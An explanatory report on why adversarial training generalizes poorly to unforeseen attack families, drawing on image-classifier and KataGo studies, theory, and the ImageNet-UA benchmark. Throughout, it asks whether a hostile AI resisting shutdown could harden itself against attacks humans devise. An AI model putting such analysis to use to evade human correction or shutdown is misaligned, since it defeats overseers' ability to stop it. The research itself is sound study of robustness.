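# Why adversarial robustness generalizes poorly to unforeseen attacks, and whether a hostile AI could overcome this

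## Adversarial attacks, threat models and attacks invented later

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep working correctly when somebody deliberately chooses its inputs to make it fail. Engineers typically improve it by attacking the system themselves and training it on the attacks that worked. The system usually resists those attacks better afterwards, but it often still fails against kinds of attack that its builders did not use, including kinds invented later. This gap is a security problem for the makers of spam filters or self-driving cars. It also raises the question of whether an AI system that turned against human interests could close the gap for itself.

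### An image and a game of Go

An *adversarial attack* is an input, or a sequence of moves, that someone chooses in order to make an AI system fail. In the best-known example, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014) changed each pixel value in a picture of a panda by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The change is invisible to people, but it made GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, switch its answer from "panda" to "gibbon" (labels from the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

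The change looks like random noise, but the attacker computes it. For every pixel value, the attacker works out whether a small increase would make the classifier's error larger or smaller, then moves the value one small step in the harmful direction:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the classifier's parameters, $J$ the error that training is meant to reduce, and $\epsilon$ the size of the step. Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a classifier that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If there are $n$ inputs and the average size of a weight is $m$, the attack shifts the total by $\epsilon m n$. For an image with 100,000 values and a step of 0.007, the shift is 700 times the average weight, although no single value changes noticeably. Random changes of the same size mostly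 cancel out. They hypothesized that neural networks behave enough like this simple sum to share its weakness.

In a game, the attacker can't change the other side's inputs directly and can influence them only through its own moves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. It won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched far enough ahead to outplay the best humans. The attacking program loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing them. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned this method from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more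 than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

### What the attacker may do

The first attack may change any pixel, but only slightly, while the second may make any move that the rules of Go allow. A *threat model* specifies what the attacker may change, what the attacker knows, and what counts as success. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, treats the threat model as part of the defence. It argues that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker free to do anything could repaint the panda as a gibbon or flip bits in the network's memory. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), classifies attacks in nearly the same way, by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Results from different threat models cannot be compared. According to the survey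 *Physical AI* (2026), an attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attack's aim) is meaningful only under a stated threat model.

For images, researchers usually limit the size of the change, which they measure in several ways. Suppose an attacker alters only three pixel values, by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The L1 size of this change is the total, 0.5. The L2 size is the Euclidean length, $\sqrt{0.01+0.04+0.04}=0.3$. The L∞ size is the largest single change, 0.2. The choice of measure matters because an L∞ limit of 0.2 would let the attacker change every pixel in the picture by 0.2, while an L1 limit of 0.5 would not. Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits match real threats badly, but defend them as a well-defined place to start, because a system that fails under them will almost certainly fail in more realistic conditions. A system that withstands attacks within these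 limits may still fail in those conditions.

Attacks that alter inputs in the same way form an *attack family*. Small changes to every pixel are one family, and warping, which shifts parts of the picture slightly sideways, is another. Attacks from two families can look equally harmless to a person but change pixel values by very different amounts. For example, if a warp moves the edge of a black letter on white paper by one pixel, the pixels along that edge switch between black and white, which exceeds any small L∞ limit (a cap on how much each pixel can change).

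An attacker with *white-box access* knows the system's weights, the numbers set by training, while one with *black-box access* can only send inputs and look at outputs. Wang and colleagues worked between the two, since they could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. Most tests of robustness assume white-box access because it permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of a defence, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains. Carlini and colleagues give an older reason, Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by sending queries.

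### Training against attacks

Training a network on attacks, or *adversarial training*, worked well early on against the type of attack used in training. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network for classifying handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of attacked images without adversarial training and 17.9% with it. Training on random noise of the same size made little difference, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% in two control experiments.

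Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In the formula, $L$ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the system's answer is. The inner part is the attack. For an input $x$ with correct answer $y$, it searches a set $S$ of allowed changes for the change $\delta$ that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer part is the training, which adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make these worst losses, averaged over the data $\mathcal{D}$, as small as possible. To carry out the attack, Mądry and colleagues started from a random allowed change and took many small steps that raised the loss, moving the result back into $S$ whenever it left the set. Their best network for handwritten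 digits kept a robust accuracy (the share of inputs it still handled correctly under attack) of more than 89% against the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, the figure was 46%.

The set $S$ has to be there before training can begin. Mądry and colleagues call this the first step, and they chose an L∞ limit, leaving richer notions of similarity to future research. If the worst loss is small for every input, then no allowed change fools the system. About a change outside $S$ the formula is silent, since training never measured one. (The guarantee is a little shaky even inside $S$: the search finds very harmful changes, but its inventors could not exclude rare ones that are worse.)

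Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, tried training on the digits with a bigger set of allowed changes. Mądry's team had used an L∞ limit of 0.3, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart. At 0.4 and above, training collapsed, and the network got only about 11% of even the unaltered digits right, roughly the same as guessing. A limit as large as 0.5 is hopeless because it lets the attacker turn every picture into the same even grey.

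### Attacks the defender does not know

Real attackers use attacks outside the set that the defender chose. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their advertisements to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of advertisements. The paper defines an unforeseen attack as one that the designer of the defence did not know of and that does not change what a human would recognise the input as, so repainting a picture of a panda as a gibbon does not count. This report uses *unforeseen attack* for an attack from a family that the defender did not use, or did not know of, when building the defence. NIST warns that many current defences are used because they appear to work in practice, and that new attack techniques may defeat them.

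Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, make the idea exact by describing a game. The rules first fix a set $K$ of attacks that can occur once the system is in use. $K$ may be infinite. They also fix a set $K_{\text{learner}}$, which is no larger and holds the attacks that the defender (the "learner") knows about. The defender then trains a model $h$ using only the data and $K_{\text{learner}}$. Finally, the model faces all of $K$, and the defender wins if

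$$\frac{\text{err}(h;K)}{\min_{h^*}\text{err}(h^*;K)}\leq\gamma$$

The numerator is the model's error under the attacks in $K$. The denominator is the lowest error that any model of the permitted type could reach, so the defender only has to come close to that error. If the lowest reachable error is 20% and $\gamma$ is 1.5, the defender still wins with an error of 30%.

With *full knowledge*, the set of attacks the defender knows about is identical to the set the attacker may use, as ordinary adversarial training assumes. With *partial knowledge*, the two sets overlap but differ. For example, the defender may know about some small pixel changes, while the attacker may use any change that leaves the picture recognisable. With *no knowledge*, the sets have nothing in common, as when a defender prepares for invisible changes and the attacker pastes a conspicuous patch onto the image. Dai and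 colleagues regard partial knowledge as the realistic case for image classifiers, because attackers can keep using old attacks while they develop new ones. They tested 16 defended models, none of which had trained on every attack, and each did worse than random guessing against the attack that lowered its accuracy most.

The outcome also depends on how the error is scored. If it is averaged over all of $K$, one family that the defender overlooked adds little to it. If it is the error under the worst attack, the defender can lose because of one such family, and an attacker who is free to choose will look for that family. The attacker can also adapt to the model within each family, because each attack in $K$ is a procedure that takes the finished model and searches for the most harmful input of its type. The rules do fix the list of families, so an attack invented later counts as one that was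 already in $K$ but that nobody had found.

### Three failures that look alike

When a defence falls, people tend to say that it did not generalize. Often that is the wrong description.

Some defences never worked, even against the attacks they were designed to stop. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Seven of them relied on disrupting the gradient, which an attacker uses to work out how to change each pixel. A defence might pass every image through a clean-up step that has no gradient. This stalls the attacker's search, but inputs that fool the classifier still exist. Athalye and colleagues ran the clean-up step as usual and calculated the gradient as though the step left the image unchanged. With this and related techniques, they defeated six of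 the seven defences completely and the other partly, while staying within each defence's stated threat model. These failures are therefore evidence of poor testing and show very little about unforeseen attacks.

Mądry's defence was among the nine and held up, with 47% robust accuracy on the colour photographs, but it is weak against attacks outside its threat model. Sharma and Chen attacked the digit network, which had been trained against L∞ changes of up to 0.3, with a method that instead keeps the L1 size small, changing some pixels a great deal while keeping the total change low. They built their attacks on three undefended networks, and in one setting the defended network misclassified 99.6% of the resulting images. The usual L∞ attack worked just as often when its limit was raised to 0.8, but it needed nearly five times as much total change and left visible noise all over the picture.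 Carlini and colleagues would not call this breaking the defence, which was never claimed to resist such attacks. They do count it as important research, since it suggests that the robustness claimed for the defence may be less useful in practice than it seemed.

Some defences stop the attack they were designed for but fail against a new one. Before they found the ring attack, Wang and colleagues had a simpler attack that tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while it was behind. They gave KataGo a fixed rule against early passing, and the old attack lost all 1,000 games. They then repeated their training procedure against the repaired program and found the ring attack. This second attack took about a hundred times as much computing as the first. It is unclear how much of that increase the rule caused, because the second attack also had to work when KataGo searched ahead.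 *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that KataGo later trained on the ring attack as well, and still lost to newly trained versions of it.

If the threat model is "any legal moves", the repaired KataGo was not robust either. The case differs from the ICLR defences in what the defender can fairly claim. The rule against early passing did stop a known attack, but this did not show that KataGo was safe from an attacker who could try again. Testing that requires an *adaptive attack*, one designed or tuned against the particular defence, rather than a fixed list of old attacks. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a work on systems that predict and act in an environment, likewise says that testing one fixed attack against one fixed defence cannot support a claim about an attacker who knows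 the defence or can keep trying.

### When the defender is a hostile AI

When the AI system is instead a *hostile AI*, one that pursues aims against human interests and resists being stopped, humans become the attackers. If very capable systems go on failing in these ways, humans might still be able to defeat such an AI, even one that had outclassed them in most other respects, by finding an attack it had not prepared for. The AI might try *hardening* itself, which means changing itself so that attacks on it fail more often. In the terms of the game, it would have to train with its own $K_{\text{learner}}$ against a $K$ that includes whatever humans think of next.

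## Proofs about conflicting defences and attacks unknown in training

An AI that tried to harden itself could fail because its defences conflict, so that resisting one attack family leaves it vulnerable to another. It could also fail because nobody has shown it the attack it needs to prepare for. Theorists have studied both problems. Unlike an experiment, a proof covers every system that meets its assumptions, including systems far more capable than today's. But the assumptions are strong, and most conclusions about real systems depend on them.

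### A task where two defences exclude each other

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, analysed a made-up task in which the right answer $y$ is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The classifier receives one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature, $x_0$, equals $y$ with a probability of at least one half (say 95%) and otherwise equals $-y$. Each of the weak features $x_1,\dots,x_d$ is normally distributed with mean $y\eta$ and variance 1, where $\eta=\alpha/\sqrt{d}$ for some constant $\alpha$.

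With 10,000 weak features and $\eta=0.04$, the sign of any single weak feature matches the answer only 51.6% of the time. But when the answer is +1, the sum of the weak features has a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 100, so it has the wrong sign only about once in 30,000 cases. The classifier can therefore do well using either the strong feature or the sum.

An attacker with an L∞ limit of 0.08 can lower every weak feature by 0.08 when the answer is +1. This moves the mean of each from 0.04 to −0.04 and the mean of their sum from 400 to −400, where it would be if the answer were −1. The strong feature drops from 1 to 0.92 at worst and keeps its sign. An attacker with an L1 limit of 2 can use all of it to change the strong feature from 1 to −1. Changing the weak features instead would move their sum by only 2, from about 400 to about 398. So a classifier that relies on the strong feature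 resists the L∞ attack but fails against the L1 attack, and one that relies on the sum does the reverse.

A cleverer classifier might be expected to combine the features and resist both. Tramèr and Boneh proved that none can. Let $S_\infty$ be the set of L∞ changes with $\epsilon=2\eta$, and $S_1$ the set of L1 changes with $\epsilon=2$. Then every classifier $f$ for this task satisfies

$$\mathcal{R}^{\text{avg}}_{\text{adv}}(f;S_\infty,S_1)\geq \frac{1}{2}$$

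The left side is the average of two error rates, one under the worst change in $S_\infty$ and one under the worst change in $S_1$. A classifier that always answers +1 already has an average error of one half.

The proof is short. Suppose an input arrives with a strong feature of +1 and weak features that centre on −0.04. Perhaps the answer was +1 and an L∞ attacker reversed the weak features. Perhaps the answer was −1 and an L1 attacker reversed the strong one. Both histories produce inputs with exactly the same statistics, so any reply is right for one history and wrong for the other. If $r_\infty$ and $r_1$ are these two attacks, the accuracies add up to one:

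$$\Pr[f(x+r_\infty)=y]+\Pr[f(x+r_1)=y]=1$$

A classifier that is right 90% of the time under this L∞ attack is right 10% of the time under this L1 attack. Other changes within the limits may lower its accuracy further, so its worst-case accuracies against the two types of attack add up to at most 100%.

In this task, no defender can resist both families of attack, even with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the attacks, their limits and the data distribution, because the attacked input no longer contains the information needed to choose between the two answers. The failure therefore does not depend on either attack being unforeseen. If real tasks were like this one, a system that learned of a new attack and trained against it would lose its resistance to the old one.

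The proof for the toy task does not apply directly to real pictures if people can still recognise them under both attacks, as Kang and colleagues' definition requires, because the pictures then still contain enough information for the right answer. Tramèr and Boneh warn that their distribution is much simpler than real data and need not be evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They hypothesise that networks are vulnerable because they learn superficial statistics with properties similar to those of the toy distribution. If so, the conflict comes from what networks happen to learn, and a better learner might avoid it. In their image experiments, resisting several families of attack at once usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with using a separate network for each family, which is well short of a total conflict.

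They proved nearly the same result for L∞ changes combined with small rotations and shifts. They arranged the features on a grid, made the strong feature slightly noisy, and let the attacker move it to any of $N$ positions, where it is hard to tell apart from the weak ones. A classifier can ignore all $N$ positions and use the remaining weak features, but an L∞ attacker can reverse those. Any classifier's average error is then at least one half minus a term that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 49 positions. With at least 200 weak features and $\alpha=2$, one classifier can keep its error below 10% under the L∞ attack, and another can do so under the shifts. According to the paper's numerical estimate, no single classifier gets its average error much below 42.5%.

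Whether one classifier can resist both attacks depends heavily on the exact limits on the attacker. Take 10,000 weak features again, but with $\eta=0.02$, an L∞ limit of 0.03, an L1 limit of 3, and a strong feature that is right 97.7% of the time. One classifier can now resist both attacks to some degree. It multiplies the sign of the strong feature by 3 and adds 0.02 times the sum of the weak features. When the answer is +1, the strong feature normally contributes 3 and the weak ones contribute 4 on average, for a total of 7. The L∞ attack lowers this total by 6. The L1 attack also lowers it by about 6, because it can flip the sign of the strong feature but do no further damage there, and the rest of its allowance hardly affects the sum of the weak features. The average total stays just above zero under either attack. Tramèr and Boneh showed that this classifier is wrong at most 35% of the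 time, even if the attacker picks the more harmful of the two attacks for each input.

An attacker who mixes the two does better. Two thirds of the L∞ allowance is 0.02, which exactly cancels the means of the weak features. One third of the L1 allowance is 1, which sets the strong feature to zero. Only noise remains, so no classifier can do better than chance. A defence can therefore hold against each of two families of attack, and against an attacker who chooses between them, and still fail against an attack that only combines the two.

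### When ignoring a change is the mistake

In the toy task the right answer stays the same whatever the attacker does, but a large enough change to a picture alters what it shows, and the system should then change its answer. This matters because the obvious response for a defender who does not know which attack is coming is to train against larger changes. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) worked out the drawbacks of doing so in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

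Small changes to an input can make a model fail in two ways. In a *sensitivity* attack, the change alters the model's answer but not the true label, as when a model classified a slightly altered photo of a panda as a "gibbon". In an *invariance* attack, the change alters the true label but not the model's answer. For example, changing just 20 pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, and a network trained to ignore changes of that size may still answer "3".

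Avoiding both is hard because the usual measures of how much an image has changed match human judgement badly. Tramèr and colleagues altered a photograph of a goldfinch in two ways, each with an L2 size of 19. One alteration added random noise that people can't see, and the other replaced the bird with a pineapple. A network that resists every L2 change of that size has to give the same answer for all three images.

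Suppose the nearest picture with a different label is at a distance of 5 from the original, and a harmlessly shifted copy of the original is at a distance of 8. No training limit gets both pictures right, because a limit below 5 leaves the shifted copy unprotected, while a limit of 8 protects the copy but forces the wrong answer onto the other picture.

A better measure of distance would remove the conflict. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every picture is closer to all pictures with its own label than to any picture with another label. They proved that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the whole classification task, because anyone who had one could classify perfectly from a single labelled example of each class, by picking the nearest example. A defender therefore can't avoid that task by finding the right notion of similarity first and getting robustness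 from it. Robustness remains possible for a system that already classifies everything correctly, since it could in principle use its own judgement as the measure.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this trade-off on handwritten digits, with an L∞ limit of 0.4. Sharma and Chen's training had failed at this limit, but another group had since built a network with a *certificate*, a mathematical proof that it would classify at least 87% of the test images correctly, by their original labels, under any change within the limit. Tramèr's team searched for changes within the same limit that would make human readers see a different digit. For each digit, a program found the closest match among slightly shifted and rotated digits of other classes and altered the original towards it. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand in a simple image editor.

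Forty people labelled the results. At least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the hand-edited ones. The certified network agreed with people on 63% of the automatic images but only 12% of the hand-edited ones, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would. The certificate was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed that the network's answer would stay the same on images where it should have changed.

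Networks without a certificate had the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues tested networks on images that people labelled differently after changes of up to 0.3. An undefended network gave the new label for 33% of these images, while one adversarially trained at that limit gave it for none. Networks also agreed with people less as the training limit rose.

Ordinary tests miss this because the digits in the standard collection are all centred and straightened, so a network can do well using cues that would be unreliable elsewhere. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in this collection, and L∞ changes of 0.4 hardly affect it. Rotating and shifting the training images before attacking them made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended network.

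The problem comes from using one fixed measure of similarity for every input, as most defences do. A hostile AI that prepared for unknown attacks by ignoring a wider range of changes would run the same risk, because its opponents could make a change that matters without the AI reacting.

### Learning from an attacker

Both of these conflicts can arise even when the defender knows exactly what the attacker may do. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) examines what a defender can achieve without that knowledge. Instead of a description of the allowed changes, the learner has access to a *perfect attack oracle*. The learner gives the oracle a classifier and a labelled example, and the oracle either confirms that no allowed change to the example fools the classifier or returns a change that does.

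Their simplest algorithm resembles adversarial training with an unusually good attacker. It queries the oracle on each training example and updates the classifier whenever the oracle returns a successful attack. It repeats this until a full pass through the examples produces no successful attacks. Montasser and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, the resulting classifier very probably has a low error rate under attack on new examples from the same source, whatever the allowed changes are. The proof assumes that the learner chooses from a class of classifiers that has a finite *Littlestone dimension* and includes at least one classifier that resists every allowed change.

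The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner, if the learner is told the right answer after each guess. For example, suppose the learner must find a cut-off on a line, above which the answer is always "yes", from 1,024 possible cut-offs. If it bases each guess on the middle remaining cut-off, every mistake eliminates at least half of the candidates, so it makes at most ten mistakes. If the cut-off can be any real number, the opponent can always pick another point within the remaining range and keep forcing mistakes forever. Learning from randomly drawn examples is easy in both cases, which shows how much harder a deliberate opponent makes the task.

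A finite Littlestone dimension is necessary as well as sufficient. If it is infinite, no fixed number of questions to the oracle is enough for every set of allowed changes. More ordinary data cannot always make up for asking fewer questions. For the cut-offs, the number of questions must grow with the Littlestone dimension even if the learner knows the distribution of ordinary examples perfectly. Montasser and colleagues conclude that theorists should count how much knowledge of the allowed changes a method uses, rather than take that knowledge for granted.

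An oracle is hard to build in practice, because its programmer has to specify the allowed changes and a perfect search is generally intractable even when those changes are simple. For an imperfect attacker, such as the search that Mądry's team used, the paper's guarantee is narrower: the trained classifier will resist future attacks from that same attacker, provided the attacker does not learn or adapt. A stronger attack program may still defeat it easily. If a hostile AI trained only against attacks of its own making, the guarantee would cover future attacks by the AI itself, but not different attacks devised by people.

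Montasser and colleagues also considered a system that keeps learning while in use. The attacker knows the current classifier and tries to find an allowed change that fools it. After each attempt, the learner sees the altered input, finds out the right answer and updates. However long this continues, the number of successful attacks is at most the Littlestone dimension. This bound holds for any attacker and any set of allowed changes, even if nobody foresaw them.

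This proof is the most favourable to a hostile AI of any in this area, but it requires the system to survive each successful attack, notice it, and learn what the right answer would have been. A spam filter can do this many thousands of times, but an AI that people are trying to shut down might not survive the first successful attack.

The cap can also be too high to be useful. A network with a million 32-bit weights has at most $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so the halving strategy from the cut-off example would limit an attacker to 32 million successes. Even this cap is unattainable in practice, because the learner would have to keep track of every setting not yet ruled out.

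The cap also requires that some classifier can resist everything the attacker may do. No such classifier exists in Tramèr and Boneh's first task, so an attacker who may use both attacks can keep winning indefinitely. Montasser and colleagues have a version of their oracle result for such cases, but it only guarantees an error close to the best achievable, which doesn't help when the best achievable error is one half.

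### Bounding the damage from a wider set of attacks

In all of these models the learner sees the attacks in some form, before or after deployment. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) dropped this assumption in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*. They studied how much worse the loss under attack can become when the defender trains against a source set $S$ of changes and the attacker then uses a larger target set $T$ that contains $S$.

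Their answer treats the classifier as two parts. A feature extractor $h$ turns the input into a list of numbers, and a top layer turns those numbers into an answer. The *variation* of $h$ across a set of changes $N$ measures how far an attacker can move the features:

$$\mathcal{V}(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2$$

For each input $x$, one finds the two altered versions whose features lie furthest apart, measures the distance between them, and averages this over all inputs. If $L_S(f)$ and $L_T(f)$ are the classifier's average losses under the worst changes in $S$ and $T$, then

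$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\leq \rho\,\sigma_{\mathcal{G}}\,\mathcal{V}(h,T)$$

The two constants limit how much the loss function ($\rho$) and the top layer ($\sigma_{\mathcal{G}}$) can magnify a difference in their inputs. If changes in $T$ can move the features by 0.1 on average and both constants are 2, the wider set of attacks adds at most 0.4 to the loss.

The defender can't compute the right-hand side, because it contains the unknown set $T$. Dai and colleagues therefore ask whether steadiness under the known changes carries over to the unknown ones. It does if there is an *expansion function* $s$, which satisfies

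$$s(\mathcal{V}(h,S))\geq \mathcal{V}(h,T)$$

for every extractor $h$ in the class, and which falls to zero as the variation across $S$ does. Given such a function, a defender who makes the features steadier under $S$ also lowers the limit on the extra loss under $T$, and can do so without knowing either $T$ or $s$. The team built a training method on this idea, called variation regularization.

Everything then depends on whether an expansion function exists. Dai and colleagues proved that one does when $S$ limits changes by one of the L measures, $T$ adds changes limited by another, and the extractor is linear and doesn't stretch changes in some directions vastly more than in others. If the known attacks can hardly move the features, such an extractor can't be stretching changes much in any direction, so other attacks within a given size can't move the features far either.

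No expansion function exists if the class contains even one extractor whose features do not vary across $S$ but do vary across $T$. The simplest case is training without any attacks. The variation across $S$ is then zero for every extractor, so it gives no bound on the variation across $T$.

A less trivial example is a network that first rounds every pixel of a purely black-and-white digit to 0 or 1. An L∞ change of 0.3 doesn't affect its features, because every pixel rounds back to its original value. But an L1 attack can change the features by using its allowance to turn a few pixels from black to white. Tramèr and Boneh found something similar in the digit network that Mądry's team had trained against L∞ changes. Its first layer worked mainly through filters that stay inactive until a pixel rises above about 0.3 or 0.7. The network had learned to block the attack it trained on in a way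 that left it open to attacks that change a few pixels a lot.

Dai and colleagues say it is unclear whether expansion functions exist for neural networks. They measured variation in networks for small colour photographs, using 315 saved versions of networks trained with an L∞ source and 315 with an L2 source. In every comparison of L∞ and L2 changes, the variation across the wider set stayed below a straight line with a fairly small slope. This is encouraging for those two families, but it describes only the networks the team trained and does not cover a family as different as warping.

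The team concedes that the bound can also be quite loose and may poorly predict the loss under new attacks. It limits only the gap between two losses, and a small gap does not mean the system is good. For example, a network that gives the same answer to every picture has no variation, so no attack can make it worse.

### Declining to answer

A classifier that has to answer every input must guess when it lacks enough evidence. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, let the classifier abstain, and could then drop almost every restriction on the attacker. An attacker with white-box access and unlimited computing power may choose any test inputs, not just small changes to ordinary ones.

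The guarantee is that the classifier makes few errors, whatever the test inputs are, and rarely abstains on inputs like those in training. Without the limit on abstaining, the guarantee would be worthless, because a classifier that abstained on every input would never make an error.

Goldwasser and colleagues assume the true labels follow some rule in a class of bounded *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of points the class can label in every possible way. This condition is much easier to satisfy than a finite Littlestone dimension. For example, cut-offs on a line have VC dimension 1, even if the cut-off can be any real number. They also assume the learner sees all the test inputs, without their labels, before answering any of them.

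Intervals on a line show why abstaining helps. Suppose the answer is "yes" inside some unknown interval, all training examples lie between 0 and 10, and those from 3 upwards are all "yes". The attacker submits 50. One interval that fits the training data ends at 11 and another ends at 100, so the data don't determine the answer. A classifier that must answer could be wrong every time, but one that abstains wherever the fitting intervals disagree avoids such errors. With enough training data, it will also seldom abstain between 0 and 10, because all the fitting intervals are nearly identical there. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, earlier work offered no guarantee of this kind even for a class as simple as intervals.

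The attacker can still do harm by making the system abstain. Montasser and colleagues point out that the classifier may refuse most of the test inputs if they are adversarial. A follow-up, *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), puts a price on this. Let each abstention cost $\alpha$ (a different quantity from the $\alpha$ in the toy task), and let the attacker corrupt a fraction $\gamma$ of the test inputs. With high probability, the learner can then guarantee

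$$\text{loss}\leq \gamma\alpha+\tilde{O}(d/n)$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $d$ measures the richness of the class, and the last term shrinks as $n$ grows. If an error counts as a loss of 1 and an abstention as a loss of 0.1, an attacker who corrupts 30% of the inputs can add at most 0.03 to the average loss, and one who corrupts every input can add at most 0.1. If abstaining is nearly as bad as being wrong, the formula gives almost no guarantee against an attacker who can corrupt most of the inputs.

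How useful this is depends on what happens after the system declines to answer. A content filter can easily send a doubtful picture to a person. Go has no neutral option, and Wang and colleagues' first attack won by luring KataGo into passing. A hostile AI acting in the world would also have to decide on each input as it arrives, whereas the proof requires the complete batch. Even if it could recognise every unfamiliar situation and hold back, its opponents could stop it from acting, without having to fool it, by repeatedly presenting it with unfamiliar situations.

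## Experiments that train on one attack and test on others

The proofs leave open whether a real network that has learned to resist one attack family will also resist another. Researchers can measure this by training a separate copy of a network against each family, then attacking every copy with every family. They put the results in a grid, with a row for each training attack and a column for each test attack. The test attack is unforeseen in every cell except those where it matches the training attack. If robustness carried over perfectly, the numbers in a column would be about the same in every row. If it didn't carry over at all, only the copy trained against a column's attack would resist it better than an undefended network.

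### Five attack families at many sizes

*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, May 2019) filled in a grid of this kind. The paper used ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and photographs from 100 of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Its five families of attack were L∞, L2 and L1 changes, warping, and JPEG changes, which alter the compressed numbers that a JPEG file stores in place of pixels. Each family came in six or seven sizes, making 32 attacks in total.

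During training, the program picked a wrong category at random for each photograph and altered the photograph to push the network towards that category. The network trained only on the altered photographs. In the tests, the attacks ran for three to five times as many steps as in training, so that a network would not look robust merely because the attack had stopped too early.

Training networks on large warps made them more resistant to large warps but less resistant to all four other families of attack. L2 training transferred best to other attacks. Compared with L∞ training, it gave slightly lower accuracy under L∞ attacks and higher accuracy under every other attack.

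The range of sizes matters because the result of a test can depend heavily on the size chosen. Suppose a network trained on L2 changes and a network trained on warping both classify 80% of slightly warped photographs correctly. This could mean that robustness to L2 changes carries over fully to warping, or that such a small warp hardly affects any network. If a stronger warp lowers the first network's accuracy to 10% but the second's only to 60%, the equal scores were mostly due to the weakness of the first test.

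Badly chosen ranges can also make an attack look stronger than it is. When Kang and colleagues deliberately cut their ranges unevenly, L1 changes and warping looked stronger than in the full results. They recommend starting at a size where a network trained against the attack does about as well as an ordinary network does on unaltered pictures. They also recommend ending at a size that either lowers accuracy substantially even after such training or confuses people.

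### A score for unforeseen attacks

In August 2019, Kang and colleagues turned the grid into a benchmark called ImageNet-UA. They added fog, snow and a striped pattern known as Gabor noise, which brought the number of attack families to eight. The fog and snow are adversarial, meaning that the attacker computes where they will do the most damage. They trained one network against each family at each of six sizes, for a total of 48 networks.

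Raw accuracies under different attacks are hard to compare. Under the JPEG attack at its largest size, even training against that attack gave an accuracy of only 1.1%. The equivalent figure for the thickest fog was 64.7%. An accuracy of 10% would be astonishing in the first case and dreadful in the second. The benchmark's score, Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR), corrects for this by comparing a network $M$ with networks that trained on the attack $A$ itself:

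$$\text{UAR}(A,M)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{Acc}(A,\epsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{ATA}(A,\epsilon_k)}$$

Here Acc is the network's accuracy under the attack at size $\epsilon_k$, and ATA ("adversarial training accuracy") is the best accuracy at that size among networks trained against the same attack. For L∞ changes, the six ATA values are 84.6, 82.1, 76.2, 66.9, 40.1 and 12.9, which total 362.8. A network with accuracies of 80, 70, 50, 20, 5 and 0 has a total of 225, so its score is 62. A score near 100 means the network resists the attack about as well as a network trained against it.

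The main defences trained on L∞ or L2 changes, so the team measured unforeseen robustness by averaging the scores for the other six families. Without adversarial training, this average was 14.0. L2 training raised it to 50.7 at best. Some of the results were as follows, with sizes on a scale where black is 0 and white is 255:

| Training attack and size | Accuracy on unaltered photographs (%) | Score on L∞ | Score on L2 | Mean score on the six other families |
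|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L∞, 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
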